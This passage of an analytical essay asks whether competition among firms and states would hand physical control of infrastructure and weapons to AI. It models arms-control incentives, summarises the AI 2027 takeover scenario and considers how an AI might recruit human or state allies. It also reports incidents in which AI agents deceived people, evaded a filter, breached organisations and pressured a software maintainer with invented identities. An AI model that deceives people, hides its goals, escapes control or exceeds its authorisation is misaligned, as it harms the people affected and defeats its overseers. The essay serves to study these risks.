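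However, cars have frequent small accidents, so a careless company is soon found out. The worst failure of a power grid or chemical plant might come once in decades, and the market can't punish a careless owner for an accident that hasn't happened yet. Waymo's safety record is also one reason why the public and regulators allow its cars to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Similarly, the AI with the best safety record in a control room could be the one that the owner trusts to run without human operators.

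### How far do rules slow firms down?

Firms have raced to cut corners on safety before. Narayanan and Kapoor list American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation, where firms neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost. The races ended when regulation made the firms bear it. This fits the liability example and suggests that governments already know how to change firms' incentives.

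They don't claim it will always work. A single company might control so much that it could "take down civilization with it", and its bankruptcy would come too late to prevent the harm. They also leave out military AI, which has its own dynamics. Many of these rules came only after people had died. Regulators also introduced new automatic trading halts after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Learning from that accident was reasonable because the market recovered, but this approach is much worse for accidents that people can't undo.

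Rules can also take effect late. Narayanan and Kapoor say the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk AI, helps hold back careless adoption, though they mention credible worries that such rules are too burdensome. The EU has since postponed those requirements, including for systems in critical infrastructure, until at least December 2027. By then, a firm that has already installed an AI may have lost some of its human operators.

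AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, still defends the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI repeatedly improving itself. Cotra's forecast of self-sufficient AI within ten years depends on AI becoming far more capable, so she and the defenders of slow adoption disagree partly about whether this large exception will arise.

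### A few people on the night shift

Lee offers a different reassurance, which is that he expects people to keep doing the last few per cent of many jobs. Driverless cars taught him how hard that remainder can be to automate. In his debate with Cotra, he recalled that about ten years earlier Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

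The economics partly supports him. If the chemical plant's $20m saving comes from removing 200 operators who cost $100,000 each, removing the last two people on site would save only another $200,000. A robot that could do all their odd jobs might cost much more, in which case the owner would sensibly keep the people.

But two people who clear blockages and replace worn valves can't do the work of 200 operators. They could stop the plant by walking out, but they couldn't keep it running without the AI. Even if Lee is right that people will stay essential to production for fifty years, firms could still hand over control of it in ten years.

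### Switching off the AI and keeping the lights on

Firms' decisions eventually limit what governments can do. Barnett expects that as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible downsides of restraining it will grow, even if the danger of carrying on is greater. Investors will have put huge sums into data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Many people may also like AI because it does dangerous work, helps with medical research or keeps them company. But lost jobs and criminal misuse could turn the public against AI, even as people depend on it more.

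AI companies will also have more money to spend on lobbying. Barnett thinks their leaders are likely to oppose restraint sincerely, since people who run such companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI. The companies may use their own AI systems to persuade the public.

His plan lets people keep using existing models, which would limit what they lose through restraint. A town whose water supply depended on a harmless AI could therefore support a ban on training more powerful systems and still have water. Dependence is a much bigger obstacle when the dangerous AI itself runs the pumps. The authorities then have to keep the water flowing while they interrupt the AI, or choose between leaving it running and cutting off the town's water.

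Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating work to AI does not in itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, a way to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. The water company's directors, like the hypothetical grid engineers with an override they couldn't use, might have the legal right to disconnect the AI but no trained crew or simpler control system to take over.

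They also compare how fast two things grow. One is what AI systems can do that matters, C_AI, and the other is people's combined ability to understand, limit and interrupt them, C_control. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki say that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap may still leave enough control. But firms may have a financial incentive to widen it. The chemical plant's owner earns $20m a year from a more capable AI, at least until rivals catch up, and earns nothing from an operator who can replace the AI in an emergency.

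A company could at least keep a standby crew and test the crew by occasionally switching the AI off. If this cost each chemical plant $5m a year, an owner who did it voluntarily would lose half the plant's profit. But if the law required it of all ten plants, they could all cover the cost by raising prices less than 3 per cent, and none would be at a disadvantage to the others. The rule would stop working if customers could buy the same chemicals from a country without it.

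## Would states give AI physical control because of their rivals?

A government can require every chemical plant in its territory to keep a standby crew, but no authority can impose that rule on all governments. A state that keeps people in charge of its factories and weapons may end up poorer and weaker than a rival that lets AI run them. Leaders who fear falling behind could hand over physical control even if they distrust the AI and their voters object.

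Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made an early and very strong version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

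Vinge expected competition to defeat safeguards in the same way. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so rivals would favour the dangerous version. He didn't trust physical confinement either. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than they did. A prisoner would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds of the jailers' time. He had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

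The history of biological weapons only partly supports Vinge's claim, which he states almost as a law. The United States gave up these weapons in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty too, then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about twenty years, and the treaty had no inspections that might have exposed it. The ban failed to stop a determined cheat, as Vinge would have predicted. But the Soviet Union gained little from cheating, and the United States didn't feel forced to start making such weapons again. How well a ban holds seems to depend on how much a cheat stands to gain and how soon others find out.

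### A scenario in which both sides give way

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how a race between the United States and China might end with people handing control to AI. They also wrote a second ending in which the United States slows down and people stay in control. They tried to make the scenario as accurate a prediction as they could, using trends and about 25 tabletop exercises, but they compare the task to predicting the course of a third world war. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

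In the ending where the race continues, the main steps are these:

1. In late 2027, researchers at the leading American company find signs that its AI is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese company is only two months behind.
2. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. "Why stop when we are winning?" the company's leaders ask the president, who agrees with them.
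3. In 2028, a newer version of the AI convinces the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, and promises a defence within months. Commanders put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing.
4. Both countries set up special economic zones, where they waive the usual rules and an AI plans production. People flock there for the high pay and build factories under its instructions. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month.
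5. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace deal and a shared successor, which secretly serves their own goals. In 2030, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In December 2027, people in the story could probably still shut the AI down if it attempted a coup, so it makes itself useful and waits. This is a problem for Lee's trillion-dollar test, in which permits, curious officials and suspicious workers would stop an AI from building an arsenal. In the story, the government wants the arsenal and waives the permits, and the workers know what they are making, so the AI only has to hide its goals.

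The robot build-up in the scenario is very fast. It reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028, while Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible by the end of 2030. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the scenario includes robots of many kinds and a superintelligence designs the factories. But a slower build-up wouldn't save the people in the scenario if rivalry kept pushing both governments in the same direction for twenty years.

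The political decisions are easier to doubt. The president could have accepted China's offer, and one changed vote would have tied the committee. The scenario shows that each step could seem reasonable to the people taking it, but not how likely they are to take it. A simple model helps show what the choice depends on.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two states agree to keep people in charge of their weapons and heavy industry. In each period, a state can keep the agreement or cheat by secretly letting AI take over. If both keep it, each receives R. If only one cheats, it receives T. If both cheat, each receives P. T is larger than R because cheating is tempting, and R is larger than P because both states are worse off when both cheat.

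A payoff one period later is worth d times as much as the same payoff now. If a state cheats, the other discovers it after k periods, starts racing as well and never trusts it again. The total value of keeping the agreement is

R / (1 − d)

and the total value of cheating is

[T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If d is 0.9, then d^6 is about 0.53 and d^7 about 0.48, so restraint holds only if the other state discovers cheating within six periods. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, compared with about 28.7 for cheating that lasts six periods and about 30.9 for cheating that lasts seven.

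Patience makes a big difference. At d = 0.99, restraint would still be the better choice even if the other state took 68 periods to discover the cheat, but at d = 0.7 discovery could take no more than one period. A leader who faces an election or a war may care much less about the distant future than the country does, which makes an agreement harder to keep.

The model makes agreements look more durable by assuming that no state makes a mistake. If a state wrongly concluded that its rival had cheated, both would race forever. Real governments would probably want a way to investigate and forgive suspected cheating, although a state that did cheat could exploit that.

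### When one cheat wins for good

The threat of future racing deters a state from cheating only if its rival can still race effectively after finding out. If a few months of secret work gave one side a permanent lead, the threat would not deter cheating.

To put this into the model, let q be the chance that the cheat has such a lead by the time the other state discovers it. If so, the cheat keeps receiving T for ever. If not, both race as before. The condition becomes

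d^k ≥ (T − R) / [(1 − q)(T − P)]

With the same payoffs and d = 0.9, the time allowed for discovery shrinks quickly:

| Chance that the cheat wins for good | Latest discovery that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 periods |
| 10% | 5 periods |
| 20% | 4 periods |
| 30% | 3 periods |
| 40% | 1 period |
| 50% or more | None |

In the last row, even discovery after one period is too late. More patience doesn't help there, because a more patient state also values a permanent win more. The upper rows probably allow too much time for discovery, since q would rise the longer the cheat stayed hidden.

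The losing side might have another way to punish a cheat. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, suggests in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that if China saw that the United States would reach superintelligence three months before it, China might consider bombing American data centres, or the two countries might make a deal. The prospect of an attack would make cheating less attractive, but relying on it would be exceedingly dangerous.

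Whether a three-month lead could be decisive depends partly on how much industry AI needs. If an AI must build millions of robots and weapons before it can defeat a nuclear power, its makers have to spend a year or more on construction that satellites can see, which gives the rival time to respond. If it can win with software alone, perhaps by disabling the rival's weapons, the last row of the table applies. Lee's and Luuk's arguments that the physical world slows things down therefore also support the view that states could hold each other to an agreement.

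### A broken pledge and several pauses

AI companies face a smaller version of the same choice, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a commitment to pause development is some evidence of how they make it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required a pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability and Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

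Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause resembles Vinge's argument. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

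Later in the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work:

| Company and month | What it stopped | What had happened | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | The same attack, and worries about a new model's hacking ability | Until 28 August |
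| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of training | Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had evaded an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |

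OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the evaded filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

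So companies will sometimes stop expensive work when no law requires it, and Anthropic did so six months after dropping its promise to. Its written policy was a poor guide to its behaviour. But each of these pauses followed a specific failure by the company's own models, and those with a known length lasted only weeks. None tested whether a company would hold back for a year while a rival overtook it. Customers also kept the models they already had, so nobody had to take back control of a machine from an AI.

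In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious proposal with three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The companies were most willing to promise the step that would disadvantage them least in a race, which roughly matches the model's prediction for companies that cannot bind their rivals.

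### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments could bind the companies, but they would face the same problem with each other. Barnett argues that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind, however good its domestic rules are, so almost any lasting restraint requires rivals to check on each other.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent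 also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and that Donald Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's state news agency, Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xi's reported words are more general and don't mention weapons.

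On the same day, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had tightened its controls on advanced chips to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that China threatened countermeasures.

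These positions are compatible, since a government may want to win a race and also want a telephone line in case of an accident. But a warning channel does little to change the payoffs in the model. It could help two states avoid war over an accident while each continued to give AI control of more of its factories and armed forces. The agreement on military decisions goes further, though it depends on what counts as being "involved" and which actions are "major".

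### Weapons that don't wait for permission

Joe Biden and Xi had already made a narrower statement in November 2024, affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and included no inspections. It was fairly easy for both sides to make because neither gains much from letting software start a nuclear war, and each has good reason to fear the other's software starting one by mistake.

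Keeping people in control of conventional weapons is harder, because removing them can help an army win. Suppose that 100 attacking drones arrive within a minute and a person needs ten seconds to approve each shot. One operator can deal with six drones, so the defenders need 17 operators. Against 10,000 drones they would need almost 1,700, all making sound decisions at the same time. A drone that has to ask for permission by radio also can't fire if the enemy jams the link.

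An army could respond by moving the human decision earlier. An officer might approve an area and a time, and the drones would then choose targets within those limits. A person would still be involved, as the Shenzhen agreement requires, but would have no say over any particular attack. The officer would be in much the same position as the hypothetical grid operators, who still had their button but could no longer use it.

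American policy does not rule out such arrangements. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a consensus rule that lets any state block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty by 2026.

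Companies can also refuse to supply the AI, but they may lose government business if they do. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic's main objection to the weapons was that its models weren't yet reliable enough. That is a sensible reason to wait, but it weakens as models improve, and a government that doesn't want to wait can look for another supplier.

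Armed forces have a strong motive to resist a complete handover, since commanders want their weapons to obey them. Rivalry may therefore lead armies to use AI everywhere while keeping humans formally in command. Whether those humans have real control would depend on factors such as how often officers reject the AI's advice and whether the army has practised fighting without it.

### What arms control can and can't copy

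Rival states have restrained themselves before, even when they deeply distrusted each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in 1991. Its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried.

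In the model's terms, START kept both k and q small. A country that cheated risked being caught at the next inspection, and a few dozen hidden warheads wouldn't have won it a war against a rival with more than a thousand. The treaty could work without trust because neither side could gain much from breaking it. START is the best reply to Vinge because it shows that states can agree to limit a valuable military advantage.

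Such agreements can also end. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The arrangement had lasted about thirty years, with gaps. A delay of that length would be useful, but far from permanent.

How well the precedent fits depends on what the states agree to limit. Factories that make a million robots a month would be about as hard to hide as car factories, and the largest concentrations of AI chips are also conspicuous, so an inspector could count both. But a drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software. Even if the inspector approved the software, the owner could replace it the next day.

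A treaty could deal with this by limiting the drones themselves, whoever controls them, or by keeping their number small enough for people to supervise. States would then give up useful weapons as well as autonomy, so T would be larger and the agreement harder to reach. For AI chips, Barnett describes an extreme alternative in which states that don't trust any monitoring device disconnect the chips from power and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. The inspections would be convincing, but everyone would lose the benefits of the AI those chips could have run.

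### Is winning worth anything?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who has worked on AI safety since 2017, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that a state would want to win. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues against what he calls the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies races ahead on powerful AI and uses its lead to achieve military superiority. He quotes Amodei, who two years later asked the industry to slow down, as one of the strategy's advocates.

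Tegmark objects that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition to build it a "suicide race" because both sides lose everything if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. If he is right, the model's payoff for cheating (T) is smaller than its payoff for mutual restraint (R), so states don't need inspections to hold back.

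A state doesn't have to be certain of disaster to reach his conclusion. Suppose the winner of the race receives 5 per period if it keeps control of its AI, compared with 3 under mutual restraint, and let x be the chance that it loses control. If losing control is worth 0 per period, racing is worse than restraint on average once x exceeds 40 per cent. If it is worth −15, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Anyone who counts human extinction as a much greater loss than that will want to stop at a much lower risk.

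But this compares racing with an agreement that both sides keep. If the rival will race anyway, a state that holds back gives up its chance of winning and may still suffer the disaster. Leaders might also accept that the risk is high but fear permanent domination by the rival more. The argument is therefore a very good reason for two governments to sign a treaty, but a weaker one for either to stop alone. It also works only on leaders who believe it, and a president who is reluctant to accept guardrails because he wants to stay ahead evidently thinks winning would be worthwhile.

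Tegmark argues that a country could adopt AI safety standards out of self-interest even if its rivals did not, just as countries already regulate medicines and aircraft for their own benefit. He notes that a nuclear reactor can't win approval until someone has quantified its risk of meltdown. He would require a similar numerical guarantee from AGI developers and ban AGI until they could provide one. Once the United States and China had each adopted such standards, both would, in his view, gain by pressing other countries to follow.

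The comparison with medicines is only partly right, because an American ban on a poisonous drug protects Americans even if China allows it, but an American ban on AGI wouldn't protect them from AGI built in China. The AGI ban might still help by removing the leading competitor and giving China less reason to hurry. Tegmark could also fairly say that a government that expects its own companies to lose control of AGI gains nothing by letting them build it first.

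In the meantime, he would go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and which helps them achieve particular goals. He counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. His plan would avoid the worst version of the race but leave much of the pressure for a handover in place. Two states that had both banned AGI could still compete to put controllable AI in charge of their drones, ports and power grids, and after twenty years both could lack the people to run them.

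## Could an AI recruit people or states to act for it?

In the races described so far, people use AI against each other. A misaligned AI could also try to recruit people to act for it. With enough helpers, it wouldn't have to take physical control from anyone, because the helpers could use the control they already had to do what the AI asked.

Some helpers would not know they were working for an AI, such as a paid courier or a deceived engineer. Others might help it knowingly, for money or because they thought it deserved power. A state or an armed faction might also accept an offer of wealth, medicine or military advantage. A state could give the AI more than a deceived engineer, whose one favour a careful colleague may undo. The state can provide land, electricity and an army, and can turn inspectors away at the border.

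### Helpers who don't know

Lee expected the workers in a killer-robot factory to realise what they were making and tell the government. Most jobs reveal much less about their purpose. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, its model GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers set up the test and helped with some of the steps, so GPT-4 was not hiring people on its own initiative.

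A more recent case involved less prompting. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 122 runs of a hacking test. In ten of them, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, it invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

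The agent was trying to pass a test, and it's uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. So this is poor evidence that AI systems want power, but better evidence that an AI may try to use strangers when they stand between it and a goal. The defence was also ordinary, because the maintainer only needed to refuse bad code, whoever sent it, and didn't need to know that an AI was behind the request.

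### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. They measured the change in agreement against a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

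| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

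The AI won mostly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were bad at telling which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. An AI that had to speak aloud at the pace of ordinary conversation might lose much of this advantage, though the researchers didn't test this.

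In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

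If an AI needs only one favour from a stranger, a persuasive effect that lasts an hour can be enough, but it would have to keep persuading an ally it needed for years. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Changing somebody's opinion of a policy, or getting 21 pence from them for a famous charity, is also far easier than getting them to sabotage their employer, so the experiments don't measure how many people an AI could turn into traitors.

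### People who would help knowingly

An ally who knows the plan is more useful to an AI than a dupe, because the ally can keep a secret and improvise when something goes wrong. One well-placed person can do a lot of damage. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, even though part of the CIA's job was to catch spies.

People might help an AI because they are fond of it, as well as for money. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Those users only wanted a product back, but their complaints show that some people would object to switching off a model they were fond of.

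The trouble with knowing allies is that any of them can talk. If an AI has n of them, and each has a 2 per cent chance of going to the authorities in a given year, the chance that at least one does so within the year is

1 − 0.98^n

If each ally independently had a 2 per cent chance of revealing the plot, the chance that at least one would do so is 18 per cent for ten allies, 87 per cent for a hundred, and practically certain for a thousand. People who turned the AI down could also talk. Secret recruitment therefore seems a good way to get a few insiders, but not the tens of millions of workers on whom AI now depends. This is much less of a problem for a government, which can employ people openly and lock up those who object.

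### Offers to states

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman says an AI trying to take over could "offer tech and other advantages to collaborating countries". It could also threaten people with biological weapons, seize infrastructure through cyberattacks and build robot armies.

The offer and the threats would reinforce each other, because a country that refused might face both a hostile AI and a neighbour the AI had armed. Countries with little to lose, such as one already losing a war, would presumably be the most likely to accept. Some governments might think they were acquiring a powerful tool rather than taking sides.

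A state could accept an offer it dislikes because it fears that other states will accept. Suppose an AI approaches ten states and needs only one. A state's position is worth 10 if everyone refuses, 6 if it accepts, and 2 if it refuses while another state accepts. All ten would be better off if they all refused. But a state does better by accepting if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that another state will accept. If the other nine decide independently, the chance passes 50 per cent when each is more than about 7 per cent likely to accept. A rumour that one government was negotiating could be enough to raise a state's estimate above 50 per cent.

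### Cortés and his allies

Small groups have sometimes conquered large societies by recruiting within them. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests of the early 1500s to argue that a takeover need not start with overwhelming force. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

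Cortés's case depended most clearly on allies. After fighting their way out of the Aztec capital with heavy losses, the Spaniards took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs. By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so roughly 99 per cent of his army was local. The Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled over their allies too.

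Cortés didn't need every city's support. Some stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some were neutral, and some joined him and then left. An AI could likewise fail to win over most of the world and still find enough help in the rest.

There are good reasons to be careful with this comparison. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people during the campaign and threw the Aztec side into chaos, so it's hard to say how much Cortés could have done with allies alone. Albuquerque took ports but didn't conquer the societies around them. The three examples are also all successes, so they don't show how often such ventures fail. When Pánfilo de Narváez led a few hundred men into Florida in 1528, for example, only four of them survived.

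Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian and that the cases didn't prove anything about AI. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion hadn't changed.

A rogue AI, unlike the Spaniards, would need its allies just to keep running. Spanish soldiers could eat whatever the locals ate, but an AI would need chips and steady electricity, and whoever hosted its servers could cut them off. This dependence should make its allies safer than Cortés's were.

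But the Tlaxcalans had much the same advantage at first. The Spaniards were beaten and exhausted when they reached Tlaxcala, which could probably have finished them off. Tlaxcala chose to help them because it hated the Aztecs more than it feared the Spaniards. I think the most useful part of the analogy is that physical control over a dangerous newcomer protects people only if they would rather use that control than make a deal with the newcomer.

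### How likely is it that somebody accepts?

Suppose that ten states or companies could each give an AI what it needed, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all ten refuse for ten years is

0.98^(10 × 10) ≈ 0.13

so there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one accepts. On these numbers, a defence that fails whenever anybody defects is a bad one.

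The calculation assumes that the parties decide independently and that each party's chance of accepting is known to be 2 per cent a year. Suppose instead that two cases are equally likely, one in which nobody would ever accept and one in which each party has a 4 per cent chance a year. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one defection falls to 49 per cent. If the chance were known to be 2 per cent but all ten parties always made the same choice in the same year, the chance of any defection would fall to 18 per cent, although the AI would then recruit all ten at once.

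Deterrence works by lowering each party's 2 per cent yearly chance of defecting. If the threat of sanctions or attack cut that to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one defection within ten years would be 18 per cent. Getting the ten-year chance below 10 per cent would require a yearly chance of about 0.1 per cent for each party, which would be hard for ten governments to sustain through changes of leader, wars and financial crises. As in a race between rival states, deterrence also depends on catching the defector early.

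One defection need not be enough for the AI, however. A small state might shelter some servers, but it couldn't supply all the workers, mines and chip plants that AI needs, and other countries could blockade it. If the AI needs several of the ten parties, the same 2 per cent gives a more comforting result:

| Parties the AI needs | Chance that at least this many defect within ten years |
|---|---|
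| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 2% |

These figures again assume that states decide independently, which is harder to defend here because once one state had accepted, its rivals would have a new reason to do the same. The figures in the lower rows would then be too low. Still, the table shows why it matters how much industry an AI needs. An AI would probably find one host country eventually, but it might never win over half the world's major economies.

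### Promises that don't bind

A state that helps an AI take over can't be sure the AI will reward it afterwards. The AI may intend to share the gains, but nothing will force it to once it is strong enough to ignore its ally. The political scientist James Fearon described this problem in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Two sides that both prefer a bargain to a war may still fight, because one of them is growing stronger and can't commit to not using that strength later.

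The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this reasoning to people and AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). In one of their examples, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would do better to agree on a split that gives each more than 40 per cent.

Extending the example shows how an AI's growing power can prevent a peaceful deal. Suppose people would have a 90 per cent chance of beating the AI today but only a 10 per cent chance in ten years. If they fought today, people could expect 72 per cent of all resources (0.9 × 80) and the AI 8 per cent. In ten years the AI could expect 72 per cent from a war, so it would accept no less in a peaceful deal, and people would get at most 28 per cent. People therefore gain by attacking now. Both sides would be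 better off than if they fought if the AI could commit to accepting 20 per cent for ever, but no court could enforce that promise once the AI was strong.

A government considering an AI's offer has a similar problem. Let a be the value of what it receives in advance, b the value of what the AI promises for later, p the chance that the AI keeps its promise once it no longer has to, and c what the state stands to lose by making the AI powerful. Accepting makes sense only if

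a + p × b > c

If an AI gives a government benefits worth 10 in advance and promises another 100 later, and the government would lose 40 by helping, then helping is worthwhile only if the government believes there is more than a 30 per cent chance of the AI keeping its word. If the AI provides 45 in advance, the government gains even if the AI breaks its promise. A working vaccine could be such an advance benefit, since it stays useful even if the AI that designed it turns hostile.

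So the commitment problem does protect against a deal in which a country hands over its army in return for a share of the world. It does much less to prevent a long series of small exchanges, each worthwhile to the government at the time. A ruler may also assign c a very different value than his people would, particularly if the AI offers to keep him in office.

### The case for making deals

Salib and Goldstein think that trade with AI could make people safer. They start from a situation in which the law treats an AI as property. Its owner can delete or retrain it at any time, so the AI has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. They illustrate this with invented payoffs:

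| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A peace treaty doesn't help, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

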